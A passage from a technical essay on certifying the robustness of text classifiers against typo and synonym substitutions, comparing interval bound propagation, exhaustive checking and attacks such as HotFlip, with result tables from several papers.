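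Switching to intervals after the first layer also loses some of the benefit of the budget. If the next layer averages a unit over all positions in the text, IBP assumes that the unit can reach its highest value at every position at once, even though three typos can affect only a few positions. *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* calls the earlier IBP-based methods fairly loose and proposes a way to carry simplex constraints through the hidden layers too.

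Both enclosures work best when each symbol has few substitutes. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) consider an attacker who may replace any character with any other. The box is then the same at every position and contains every possible text of that length, so IBP could certify a text only if the classifier gave all of those texts the same label. They also point out that IBP assumes a fixed input length, so it cannot directly handle inserted or deleted characters.

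### A robust prediction that the box cannot certify

Consider a text of one word with embedding (1, 0), whose only permitted substitute has embedding (0, 1). Suppose the margin is

1.5 − x₁ − x₂

The margin is 0.5 for both words, so the prediction is robust. In the box, however, x₁ and x₂ can each range from 0 to 1. Both have negative weights, so the margin is lowest when both equal 1, where it is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. IBP therefore returns "not verified", although no permitted word has the embedding (1, 1).

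With a budget of one, the simplex is the line segment between the two words. Every point on it has the form (1 − t, t), with t between 0 and 1, and the margin there is 1.5 − (1 − t) − t = 0.5. The simplex check therefore certifies the prediction, and it computes the margin only at the two ends of the segment.

The arithmetic for the box is exact, since the box contains (1, 1), which has a negative margin. The check fails because the box fits the two words badly, and different coordinates would fix this. Let s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. In (s, d) coordinates, the original word is at (1, 1) and its substitute is at (1, −1). The box around them has s fixed at 1, so it is just the segment between the words. The margin everywhere on it is 1.5 − s = 0.5, so the box check succeeds.

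Jia and colleagues pass each word's embedding through an extra layer before drawing the box. The layer processes one word at a time, so they can compute its output exactly for each permitted word. Training can then adjust the layer so the boxes fit more closely.

### Why IBP is sound but incomplete

IBP is sound because its bounds hold for every permitted text at every layer. The initial box or simplex contains the embedding of every permitted text, and each layer's rule turns valid bounds on its inputs into valid bounds on its outputs. The final bounds therefore contain the logits of every permitted text. The intervals may also contain values that no text can produce, but the certificate is still valid because a proof for a larger set also covers the smaller set inside it.

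The larger set makes IBP incomplete because it may contain a failing point, such as (1, 1) in the two-word example, even if the perturbation set does not. The same problem can arise inside the network even when the input limits are as tight as possible. Suppose the original word has the one-number embedding e = 1 and its substitute has e = −1. Two hidden units compute max(0, e) and max(0, −e), so their outputs are (1, 0) for the original and (0, 1) for the substitute. IBP allows both outputs to be 1 at once. If the margin is 1.5 minus their sum, its true value is 0.5 for both words, but IBP again gives a lower limit of −0.5. A simplex around the inputs would not help, because it and the box are both the interval from −1 to 1.

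### What a certificate costs

IBP needs about two forward passes for each text, because it computes two numbers for each unit instead of one. That number of passes does not depend on how many texts the input limits enclose. In the news dataset that Huang and colleagues used, exhaustive checking can take up to 260,282 forward passes for a single story when up to two typos are allowed. Jia and colleagues computed IBP certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while their genetic attack took hours on the same reviews and classifier. IBP is also fast enough to run at every step of training.

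The simplex takes more work than the two passes suggest, because the verifier must also run every single-swap text through the first layer. This was manageable in Huang and colleagues' experiments because they allowed only one replacement per letter. The largest simplex had 206 corners for the film-review sentences and 722 for the news stories. The number of corners stays the same as the budget grows, while the number of texts to check exhaustively rises quickly. The film-review sentence with 206 corners already has 21,116 possible texts with up to two typos.

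IBP can lose its speed advantage when the substitution sets are larger. Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed an attacker to replace, insert or delete any character, so a single edit could produce up to 85,686 variants of a news story. To adapt IBP to these edits, they ran every variant through the first part of the network, up to the layer that combines information from different positions. They then enclosed the results at that point. The adapted method works only for one edit, because stretching the enclosure does not cover several insertions and deletions.

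One comparison tested robustness to a single edit, using news classifiers trained for a different verifier. IBP took an average of 16.8 seconds and certified 27.8% of the stories. Exhaustive checking took 16.2 seconds and found that 47.9% were robust, so it was slightly faster as well as exact. IBP is more useful when the attacker may make several changes and there are too many combinations to check.

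### Where the intervals grow

Adding layers can make the intervals much wider than the true range of values. For example, if each layer rotates points in a plane by 45 degrees, eight layers bring a square back to its starting position. But IBP can only describe a region by separate limits on each coordinate, so after each rotation it uses an upright box around the tilted square. Each new box is √2 times as wide as the last, and after eight layers the interval is 16 times as wide as the true range. Huang and colleagues used networks with only a few layers and expected the bounds to loosen in deeper ones. The growth depends on the weights, and adversarial training doesn't train them to keep IBP's intervals narrow.

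Recurrent networks such as LSTMs repeat the same calculation for every word, so their depth grows with the length of the text. If each word widened an interval by 5%, a 200-word review would widen it by a factor of more than 17,000. The sigmoid and tanh functions in an LSTM keep many of its values within fixed ranges, so the intervals for those values cannot grow without limit. But an interval that covers almost the whole range barely limits the value, so it is of little use to IBP. Jia and colleagues suggest that the growth of intervals over many repeated calculations may explain why IBP certified fewer reviews for LSTMs than for their other networks.

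A long chain does not always prevent certification. Jia and colleagues also trained an LSTM on IBP's bounds to recognise whether a sequence's first and last words matched. An attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. IBP certified all 1,000 test sequences, although these were artificial and probably at most ten words long, the limit used in training.

Multiplication can make intervals grow especially fast in attention layers. If two quantities both lie between −1 and 1, their product does too. If both lie between −2 and 2, IBP allows a product between −4 and 4, so doubling the width of the inputs quadruples the width of the result. Attention multiplies varying quantities twice, first to compute the scores and then to combine the weights with information from the words. It also mixes information between positions, so one substitution can widen intervals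 throughout the text.

These problems matter for transformers, the networks behind modern language models, because transformers contain many attention layers. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) identifies products of varying quantities and dependence between positions as the main difficulties in verifying them. Its method gives significantly tighter bounds than a version of IBP adapted to transformers, but the products remain hard to bound even with more precise methods. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) develops tighter bounds for softmax but leaves for future work the problem of finding tight convex bounds on the products in attention.

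## What happens when these models are checked exhaustively and by a verifier?

Huang and colleagues used shallow networks and small budgets, so they could run an attack, an exhaustive check and IBP on the same classifiers.

### Short reviews and news stories

The experiments used two datasets, SST and AG News. SST has 67,349 training sentences and 1,821 test sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. AG News has 120,000 training stories and 7,600 test stories. One classifier processed the reviews word by word, another processed them character by character, and a third processed the news stories character by character.

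All three have a single convolutional layer with 100 filters. Each filter slides along the text and covers five words or characters at a time, or ten characters in the news classifier. The network averages each filter's output over the whole text and computes the logits from the averages. The news classifier has two extra layers of 100 units before the logits.

Huang and colleagues compared ordinary training, random augmentation, adversarial training with HotFlip, and IBP training. IBP training adds a loss computed from the worst logits that IBP's bounds allow. Random augmentation and adversarial training gave equal weight to the original and the altered text. Training allowed up to three swaps, as did the tests on reviews. The tests on news stories allowed only two, because checking every combination of three typos in a story would have taken too long.

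| Classifier | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST characters, 3 typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | Random augmentation | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST words, 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | Random augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
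| | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News characters, 2 typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | Random augmentation | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Testing only with HotFlip overstates how well adversarial training works on the character-level reviews. Accuracy under attack doubles to 74.9%, only about four points below clean accuracy. But robust accuracy, which requires the classifier to be correct on every permitted variant of a sentence, is 25.8%. For about 894 of the 1,821 test sentences, HotFlip failed to find a variant that fools the classifier even though at least one exists.

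Adversarial training raised this classifier's robust accuracy from 10.3% to 25.8%. But surviving HotFlip was still weak evidence of robustness, since only 28% of the sentences that survived were robust with ordinary training and 34% with adversarial training. Most of the apparent improvement against HotFlip came from additional sentences that survived the attack but were not robust.

Surviving HotFlip was a much better sign of robustness for the other two classifiers. After adversarial training, 97% of the word-level reviews and 95% of the news stories that survived HotFlip were robust. On the news stories, robust accuracy rose by 16.5 points, while accuracy under HotFlip rose by 10.1 points. Adversarial training therefore also fixed errors that HotFlip had not found in the ordinary model.

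Huang and colleagues link the large discrepancy on character-level reviews to the size of the perturbation sets. Three swaps can produce at most 5,136 texts from a sentence at the word level and 1,436,026 at the character level. Size can't be the whole explanation, because two typos can produce 260,282 texts from a news story, about fifty times the word-level maximum, and HotFlip still missed few errors there. The news test was probably easier because the classifier had trained against three typos but faced only two, and because two typos affect a smaller part of a long story than three do of a short sentence.

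Some of the errors that HotFlip missed needed only one swap. The character-level classifier correctly labelled "choose your reaction : a. ) that sure is funny !" as positive, but labelled it negative when "your" was changed to "tour". At the word level, the label for a sentence praising a "romp that hollywood too rarely provides" changed from positive to negative when "gives" replaced "provides". HotFlip could make up to three swaps in these sentences, so both errors were within its limit, but its search didn't find them.

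HotFlip missed almost no errors on the IBP-trained classifiers. On both character-level tasks, accuracy under HotFlip equals robust accuracy, so the attack found an error in every text that had one. An attack's reliability therefore depends on the model under test, and a researcher who validated HotFlip on an IBP-trained classifier would greatly overestimate its reliability on an attack-trained one.

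The benefit of IBP training over adversarial training also varied widely. IBP training gave 47.3 points higher robust accuracy than adversarial training on character-level reviews, but only 1.9 points higher (about 35 sentences) on word-level reviews. On the word-level task, adversarial training also kept 3.3 points more clean accuracy.

### How many of these predictions IBP could certify

Huang and colleagues plot IBP's results for the attack-trained classifiers as curves and don't list the percentages. They write that unless a model was trained to be verifiable with IBP, the bounds are very loose and IBP fails to verify most examples.

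IBP therefore failed to certify many of the attack-trained word-level classifier's robust predictions. The classifier is robust on 74.6% of the sentences, so if IBP certifies fewer than half of all the sentences, the bound gap is more than 24.6 points. The certified share wasn't always close to zero, however, and was substantially higher when the classifiers used counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together, even after ordinary training.

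The character-level classifier has a much lower ceiling. Only 25.8% of its predictions are robust, so no sound verifier could certify more than that.

Training on IBP's bounds did not always make them tight either. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, quote a certified accuracy of 44.5% for Huang and colleagues' IBP-trained word-level classifier. Its robust accuracy is 76.5%, so the bound gap is 32 points. But on the character-level tasks, IBP certified nearly all the predictions of the IBP-trained classifiers that exhaustive checking found to be robust. One possible reason is that training could change the character embeddings but not the word embeddings.

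### Long reviews with unlimited swaps

Jia and colleagues allowed any number of word swaps, so their experiments give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, from the genetic attack, and a lower bound, from IBP. The attack kept a pool of 60 altered texts and ran for 40 rounds.

The experiments used three classifiers on IMDB film reviews. The simplest, a bag of words, averages the embeddings of all the words and ignores their order. The second passes the embeddings through a convolutional network before averaging, and the third through an LSTM that reads in both directions.

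They also used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second. One SNLI classifier is a bag-of-words model, and the other uses attention to compare the words of the two sentences.

Each cell below gives accuracy under the genetic attack, followed by certified accuracy.

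| Classifier | Ordinary training | Random augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

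These IMDB figures come from the September 2019 version of the paper, whose abstract rounds the results for ordinary training and random augmentation to 8% and 35%. The abstract in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, gives 12% and 41%. Even with the higher figures, accuracy under attack is more than 30 percentage points higher with IBP training than with either of the other methods.

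The middle column is not evidence about adversarial training, which Jia and colleagues did not test.

The augmented convolutional classifier survived the attack on 352 of 1,000 reviews, and IBP certified three of the reviews, so its true robust accuracy could be anything from 0.3% to 35.2%. Jia and colleagues measured robustness by accuracy under attack when they compared training settings, because they did not trust IBP's bounds on models trained without them.

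For the IBP-trained convolutional classifier, the two measurements nearly agree. Its robust accuracy must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, so only eight reviews in 1,000 remain undecided. But IBP training lowered clean accuracy to 81%, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

When the genetic attack succeeded against the IBP-trained classifier, it usually changed only a couple of words. Most of these errors were on reviews that the classifier had labeled with low confidence before the attack. Only 14% were on reviews where it had originally given the correct class a probability above 70%, compared with 92% after ordinary training.

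The SNLI results show most clearly that accuracy under attack is a poor guide to certification. The attention classifier trained with random augmentation reaches 70.8% accuracy under attack, close to the 73.7% of the IBP-trained one. Yet IBP certifies only 1.4% of the augmented classifier's predictions, compared with 72.4% for the IBP-trained classifier. Random augmentation raised accuracy under attack by 30.5 points over ordinary training but did not change certified accuracy.

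### LSTMs with all three measurements

Zhang and colleagues supplied the missing comparison by measuring all four accuracies on the same attack-trained models. They trained LSTMs on HotFlip's variants, then attacked the models, checked every permitted text and ran a verifier based on IBP.

They let an attacker duplicate a word or delete a stop word (a common word such as "the" or "to"), as well as swap synonyms. They specified these edits in a small language for text transformations that they had introduced in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020). In most tests, the attacker could use two kinds of edit, up to twice each.

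#### How the verifier counts edits

The verifier, ARC, relies on an LSTM reading from left to right. For example, "to the movie" and "to the film" begin with the same two words, so the LSTM has the same internal state after reading "to the" in both. ARC computes that state once and reuses it.

It also keeps separate intervals for different numbers of edits. With synonym swaps only, let H(i, j) be an interval that contains every state the LSTM can reach after i words if the attacker has replaced exactly j of them. ARC computes two intervals:

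- the result of reading the original word i from a state in H(i − 1, j)
- the result of reading any substitute for word i from a state in H(i − 1, j − 1)

H(i, j) is the smallest interval that contains both. At the end of the text, ARC combines the intervals for every permitted number of edits and checks the prediction.

For a budget of two, this takes at most five LSTM steps per word: one for no swaps, two for one swap and two for two swaps. A 200-word review therefore needs about 1,000 steps. If each word has eight substitutes, the same review has about 1.3 million permitted texts. Deletions and duplications change the length of the text, so ARC also tracks how many words the LSTM has read.

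ARC covers only attacks within the budget, which is an advantage over the box used by Jia and colleagues, but it loses precision whenever it merges two intervals. If one route leads to values from 1 to 2 and another to values from 10 to 12, the merged interval runs from 1 to 12. It includes values such as 5 that neither route can produce, and the LSTM carries them forward to the next word.

#### What the LSTM experiments found

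The table shows results for a one-directional LSTM on SST. In the HotFlip column, a sentence counts as correct only if the model correctly classifies both the original and the five most damaging variants HotFlip finds. "ARC" in the training column means training on the verifier's bounds.

| Permitted edits, up to two of each | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
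|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 71.9% | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| | Random augmentation | 84.0% | 77.0% | 74.4% | 5.5% |
| | HotFlip | 84.0% | 78.7% | 74.6% | 4.3% |
| | ARC | 82.5% | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Duplications and synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6% | 64.0% | 55.1% | 0.5% |
| | Random augmentation | 84.7% | 70.2% | 61.5% | 0.3% |
| | HotFlip | 82.5% | 75.9% | 62.0% | 0.0% |
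| | ARC | 80.2% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% |
| Deletions and duplications | Ordinary | 84.6% | 73.7% | 65.2% | 1.2% |
| | Random augmentation | 84.5% | 75.4% | 68.3% | 0.4% |
| | HotFlip | 84.4% | 80.6% | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| | ARC | 82.6% | 78.6% | 74.6% | 69.4% |

The HotFlip-trained LSTMs are robust on 62.0% to 74.6% of the sentences, but ARC certifies at most 4.3%. These models fail verification mainly because the verifier's intervals are too wide, not because the models are fragile. For every sentence in the robust accuracy column, the classifier gave the right answer on every permitted text, but in most cases ARC could not prove it.

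With duplications and synonyms, the HotFlip-trained LSTM is only two points less robust than the ARC-trained one (62.0% compared with 64.0%), but its certified accuracy is 55.4 points lower. Training on the verifier's bounds improved robustness in all three cases, but it raised certified accuracy far more.

HotFlip training also raised robust accuracy only 0.2 to 0.5 points above random augmentation, although the gap was 1.7 to 5.7 points when accuracy was measured under the HotFlip attack. These short sentences have fairly small perturbation sets, which probably helps random sampling, as it did in Ivgi and Berant's experiments on the same kind of text.

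For LSTMs that read in both directions, training on HotFlip could make a classifier less robust. With deletions and duplications, it raised accuracy under HotFlip from 72.5% with ordinary training to 79.1%, but lowered robust accuracy from 65.5% to 55.7%. With duplications and synonyms, accuracy under HotFlip rose by 13.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Only the first drop in robust accuracy is large enough to mean much on a test set of this size. ARC certified at most 0.1% of the predictions of these two HotFlip-trained models.

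Zhang and colleagues also tested Tree-LSTMs, which combine words in the order given by a sentence's grammatical structure. They used a harder version of SST with five labels, on which clean accuracy was about 50%. After HotFlip training, between 29.0% and 38.4% of predictions were robust, and ARC certified between 0.0% and 1.6%.

#### A case where the verifier did better

Certified accuracy was much higher when Zhang and colleagues designed the permitted edits for film reviews. An attacker could swap phrases such as "this is" and "it is", or "the movie" and "this film". The attacker could also shorten "one of the most" to "the most", or repeat a question mark or exclamation mark. The attacker could make one edit of each of these four kinds and replace up to two words with synonyms.

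| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.9% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 21.0% |
| Random augmentation | 79.2% | 72.5% | 71.7% | 30.5% |
| HotFlip | 79.6% | 74.3% | 72.9% | 34.5% |
| ARC | 82.3% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 74.2% |

Here HotFlip training raised certified accuracy by 13.5 points over ordinary training. The four special edits apply only where a particular phrase or punctuation mark occurs, so many sentences probably had few places to use them. Certified accuracy after adversarial training therefore depends on the permitted edits as well as the model and the verifier, and it is not always low.

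#### A very robust model with no certificates

The most extreme result comes from IMDB reviews with one or two synonym swaps allowed, few enough to check exhaustively. Zhang and colleagues compared their own training method with two designed for unlimited swaps, Jia and colleagues' IBP training and ASCC. ASCC is a form of adversarial training that uses gradients to search the whole region spanned by the embeddings of the permitted words. Zhang and colleagues used ARC to verify the models trained with all three methods.

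| Training | Clean accuracy, 1 swap / 2 swaps | Robust accuracy, 1 swap / 2 swaps | Certified accuracy, 1 swap / 2 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.8% / 76.8% | 71.0% / 68.3% | 67.0% / 64.8% |
| ASCC | 82.8% / 82.8% | 81.5% / 80.8% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| ARC | 87.7% / 86.3% | 82.6% / 78.2% | 77.8% / 71.0% |

The ASCC model is robust on 98% of the reviews it classifies correctly, with either budget. With two swaps, it is the most robust of the three models, but ARC certified none of the ASCC model's predictions.

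Certified accuracy would be a poor guide to which of these models makes fewer errors under two swaps, because it would rank the most robust model last. Someone who needs a proof for each prediction would still have reason to prefer the ARC-trained model, since exhaustive checking becomes impossible as the number of swaps grows. Zhang and colleagues kept ASCC's word embeddings fixed, although the method normally adjusts them, so its usual version might give different results.

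### Separating the two gaps

For models trained on an attack or on random variants, the table below separates the attack gap (errors the attack missed) from the bound gap (robust predictions the verifier could not certify), both in percentage points.

| Model and permitted changes | Training | Attack gap | Bound gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, SST, 3 typos | HotFlip | 49.1 | at most 25.8 |
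| Convolutional, SST, 3 synonyms | HotFlip | 2.2 | at most 74.6 |
| Convolutional, AG News, 2 typos | HotFlip | 3.9 | at most 81.6 |
| LSTM, SST, deletions and synonyms | HotFlip | 4.1 | 70.3 |
| LSTM, SST, duplications and synonyms | HotFlip | 13.9 | 62.0 |
| LSTM, SST, deletions and duplications | HotFlip | 11.9 | 68.7 |
| LSTM, SST, film-review edits | HotFlip | 1.4 | 38.4 |
| LSTM, IMDB, 1 synonym | ASCC | at most 1.3 | 81.5 |
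| Convolutional, IMDB, unlimited synonyms | Random augmentation | 0 to 34.9 | 0 to 34.9 |
| Attention, SNLI, unlimited synonyms | Random augmentation | 0 to 69.4 | 0 to 69.4 |

Where the bound gap is given as "at most" a figure, that figure is the model's robust accuracy, because certified accuracy cannot be below zero. In the last two rows, the gaps add up to 34.9 and 69.4 points, but the experiments do not show how each total splits between the gaps. The limit of 1.3 for ASCC comes from its clean accuracy, which its accuracy under attack cannot exceed.

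The two SST classifiers from Huang and colleagues have nearly the same accuracy under HotFlip, 74.9% and 76.8%, but they need different remedies. The word-level classifier is robust on most sentences, so a better verifier could in principle certify up to 74.6% of them. The character-level classifier is not robust on most sentences, so even a perfect verifier would leave 74.2% of them without a certificate, and only changes to the model could reduce that number.

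For the LSTMs, the bound gap is much larger than the attack gap in every row. This is good evidence that loose bounds are the main reason these LSTMs get so few certificates. It is weaker evidence about long texts with many swaps, because all these results involve short sentences or small budgets.

Both gaps can grow as more edits are allowed. Zhang and colleagues had trained an LSTM with ARC on two duplications and two synonym swaps, and they tested it with one to five edits of each kind. They could check every text only up to three edits of each.

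| Edits of each kind | Accuracy under HotFlip | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack gap | Bound gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 67.3% | 63.7% | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 70.0% | 64.0% | 55.4% | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 68.9% | 61.9% | 49.5% | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 67.9% | unknown | 45.0% | 22.9 in total | |
| 5 | 67.6% | unknown | 41.7% | 25.9 in total | |

Accuracy under HotFlip falls by 2.3 points between one and three edits of each kind, while robust accuracy falls by 5.4. HotFlip therefore makes the model look less sensitive to the number of edits than it is, and the certificates make it look more sensitive. With five edits of each kind, a sentence can have about 10¹⁰ variants, far fewer than the 10³¹ of the median IMDB review in Jia and colleagues' experiments. Their augmented IMDB classifiers may therefore have a substantial attack gap as well as loose bounds. On SNLI, the attacker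 can change only one short sentence, so the genetic attack probably missed fewer errors, and loose bounds more likely explain most of the 69.4 points.

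## Why are the bounds so loose on models trained this way?

In most of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the HotFlip-trained LSTMs were robust on well over half of the sentences, but the verifier certified almost none of them. Adversarial training lowers the loss on altered texts, and that loss depends only on the network's outputs. IBP's bounds also depend on how the network computes those outputs. If the network adds large quantities that cancel out, its outputs can be stable even though IBP's intervals are very wide.

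### Two networks with the same outputs

Suppose an attacker can change one word of a text, and the permitted words have one-number embeddings x between −1 and 1. A classifier has two hidden units that both compute x + 2. It subtracts one from the other and adds 0.5 to get the margin:

margin = (x + 2) − (x + 2) + 0.5

We call this classifier the subtracting network. Another classifier, the constant network, ignores x and always gives a margin of 0.5. The subtracting network also gives a margin of 0.5 for every word, so both networks are robust.

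IBP gives the two networks different bounds. In the subtracting network, each hidden unit lies between 1 and 3, so the lower limit on the margin is 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5 and IBP cannot certify the prediction. In the constant network, the lower limit is 0.5, so IBP certifies it.

With two classes and cross-entropy loss, both networks have a loss of 0.47 on every permitted word. The gradient with respect to the embedding is zero in both, so HotFlip gets the same estimates from each. Turning the subtracting network into the constant one therefore doesn't reduce the loss used in adversarial training. The worst-case loss computed from IBP's bounds is 1.70 for the subtracting network and 0.47 for the constant one, so training on those bounds favours the change.

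The bound can be arbitrarily loose. If both hidden units compute c(x + 2), the margin is still 0.5 for every word, but IBP's lower bound on it is 0.5 − 2c, which is −19.5 when c is 10. The attack loss is the same for every c, so minimizing it does not push c down. The IBP loss falls as c shrinks, and IBP certifies the prediction once c is below 0.25. A general penalty on large weights would also shrink c, but it would shrink useful weights too.

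An attack computes its loss from an actual altered input. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP bounds each unit independently, so its limits generally do not correspond to any single input. In the subtracting network, a margin of −1.5 would require x to be −1 in one hidden unit and 1 in the other.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar pair of networks. Both compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as the input rises from 0 to 1. Over that range, IBP gives an interval from 0 to 1.5 for one network and the exact interval, from 0 to 1, for the other.

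They also prove that such an alternative always exists, approximately. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some network of rectified linear units has IBP intervals that match the function's true range to within that tolerance on every box in the region. An attack-trained classifier built from such units is a continuous function, so some other network has almost the same outputs, and IBP can bound that network almost exactly.

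The theorem does not show how to train this network. Baader and colleagues build it from many small bumps on a grid, and they leave open how large it must be. The theorem also compares IBP with the true range over a box, which for text contains points that are not words. In the earlier two-word example, the margin was negative at one such point. Any network that computes the same function would also have a negative margin there, so IBP could not certify it either.

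### How cancelling weights widen the intervals

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out how much precision IBP loses in deep linear networks in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Deep linear networks multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, with no activation functions. They are too simple to be good classifiers, but a network of rectified linear units behaves like one as long as no unit switches on or off.

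Suppose each input can move by up to ε from its central value. For weight matrices W₁ to W_L, half the width of the output interval is

exact radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the absolute value of every entry in each matrix before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation and can make the bounds looser.

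In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit forms a path from an input to an output, and the path's strength is the product of its two weights. Suppose three paths have strengths 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1. The strengths add up to 0.3, so moving the input by ε moves the output by 0.3ε. IBP adds their absolute values instead, which gives a bound of 0.9ε.

Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness, τ, as the exact radius divided by the IBP radius. It is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when IBP's interval is far too wide. It is one third in the three-path example and one sixteenth in the earlier example of eight 45-degree rotations. In the subtracting network it is 0, because the two paths, with strengths 1 and −1, cancel.

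Tightness determines how stable a prediction has to be before IBP can certify it. If a linear margin equals m at the centre of the input box and has exact radius r, then

true lowest margin over the box = m − r

IBP's lower limit = m − r/τ

The prediction is robust over the whole box when r is less than m, but IBP certifies it only when r is less than τm. With a central margin of 1 and a tightness of 0.01, IBP certifies the prediction only if no permitted change moves the margin by 0.01 or more.

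IBP can therefore certify more predictions if the central margin increases, substitutions move the output less, or tightness increases. Making all the weights smaller does not help, because it shrinks the margin by the same factor as the intervals.

For a network with two weight matrices, Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on every box only if, for each input and output, all paths of nonzero strength between them have the same sign. A network with no negative weights meets this condition, but it can compute far fewer functions.

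The condition is very strict when no weight is zero. For any two inputs and any two outputs of the combined matrix W₂W₁, the signs of three of the four entries that connect them determine the sign of the fourth. A 100 × 100 combined matrix has 10,000 signs, but only 199 of them can vary freely. A network that meets the condition could not compute both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, for example, because that requires three plus signs and one minus sign.

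Setting some weights to zero removes paths and gives the network more freedom, and switching off hidden units has a similar effect. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a comparison of certified training methods for images, notes that IBP training systematically switches units off to make its bounds more precise.

### Random weights start out loose

Training usually starts from random weights, which already give IBP low tightness. For a linear network with d hidden units and independent, normally distributed weights, Mao, Müller and colleagues divide the average exact radius by the average IBP radius and get

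τ(d) = √π Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/2d)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The exact radius comes from a sum of d terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, so it grows in proportion to √d. IBP adds the sizes of all d terms, so its radius grows in proportion to d.

For 100 hidden units, the formula gives a tightness of 0.125, which means IBP's interval is eight times too wide. For 500 units, it gives 0.056. The bounds are about √2 times tighter for wide networks of rectified linear units, because roughly half of the units are inactive, which leaves fewer paths to cancel.

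Adding layers makes tightness fall exponentially. A linear network with L weight matrices, whose narrowest hidden layer has d units, has a tightness of at most τ(d)^⌊L/2⌋. With six matrices and at least 500 units in every hidden layer, tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so IBP's interval is more than 5,000 times too wide. Rescaling the random weights does not alter this, because both radii change by the same factor.

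Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in untrained convolutional networks with rectified linear units. Tightness fell gradually as they made the networks wider and exponentially as they made them deeper.

A network can also widen boxes even when it leaves all the real data unchanged. Mao and colleagues consider data that occupies only k dimensions of a much larger space. A linear network can compress each point to k numbers and then restore it perfectly. If k is 100 and those dimensions have a random orientation in a very large space, IBP's output box is about 64 times as wide as the input box. Even the tightest possible output box is about 8 times as wide. The extra width comes from points in the input box that do not resemble the data. This may also matter for text, because the permitted words are only a few points in an embedding space that often has hundreds of dimensions.

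### What training does to tightness

Mao and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to see how training changes the tightness of the bounds. An attacker could change every pixel by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of its full range.

Researchers measured tightness separately around each image by fixing the set of active units and comparing how fast the exact interval and IBP's interval grow as a tiny box around the image expands. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, this shortcut agreed with an exact calculation to within 0.5% for changes no larger than those used in training.

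The table compares adversarial training, IBP training and three methods in between. COLT does not use IBP's bounds, IBP-R uses them as a light penalty, and SABR applies IBP only to a small box around an input found by an attack. The certified accuracies were computed with a much more precise verifier than IBP, and those for COLT and IBP-R are taken from earlier papers.

| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
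|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | not given | 0.007 | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

After adversarial training, IBP's intervals were about 1,000 times too wide at the smaller radius and 140 times too wide at the larger one. After IBP training, they were 25% and 2% too wide.

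Mao and colleagues also tried radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 on a smaller network, and adversarial training barely affected tightness at any of them. They give no figure for ordinary training, but adversarial training with a radius of 0.00001 is almost the same, so ordinary training probably leaves the bounds about as loose. Adversarial training therefore seems to preserve looseness that was already there.

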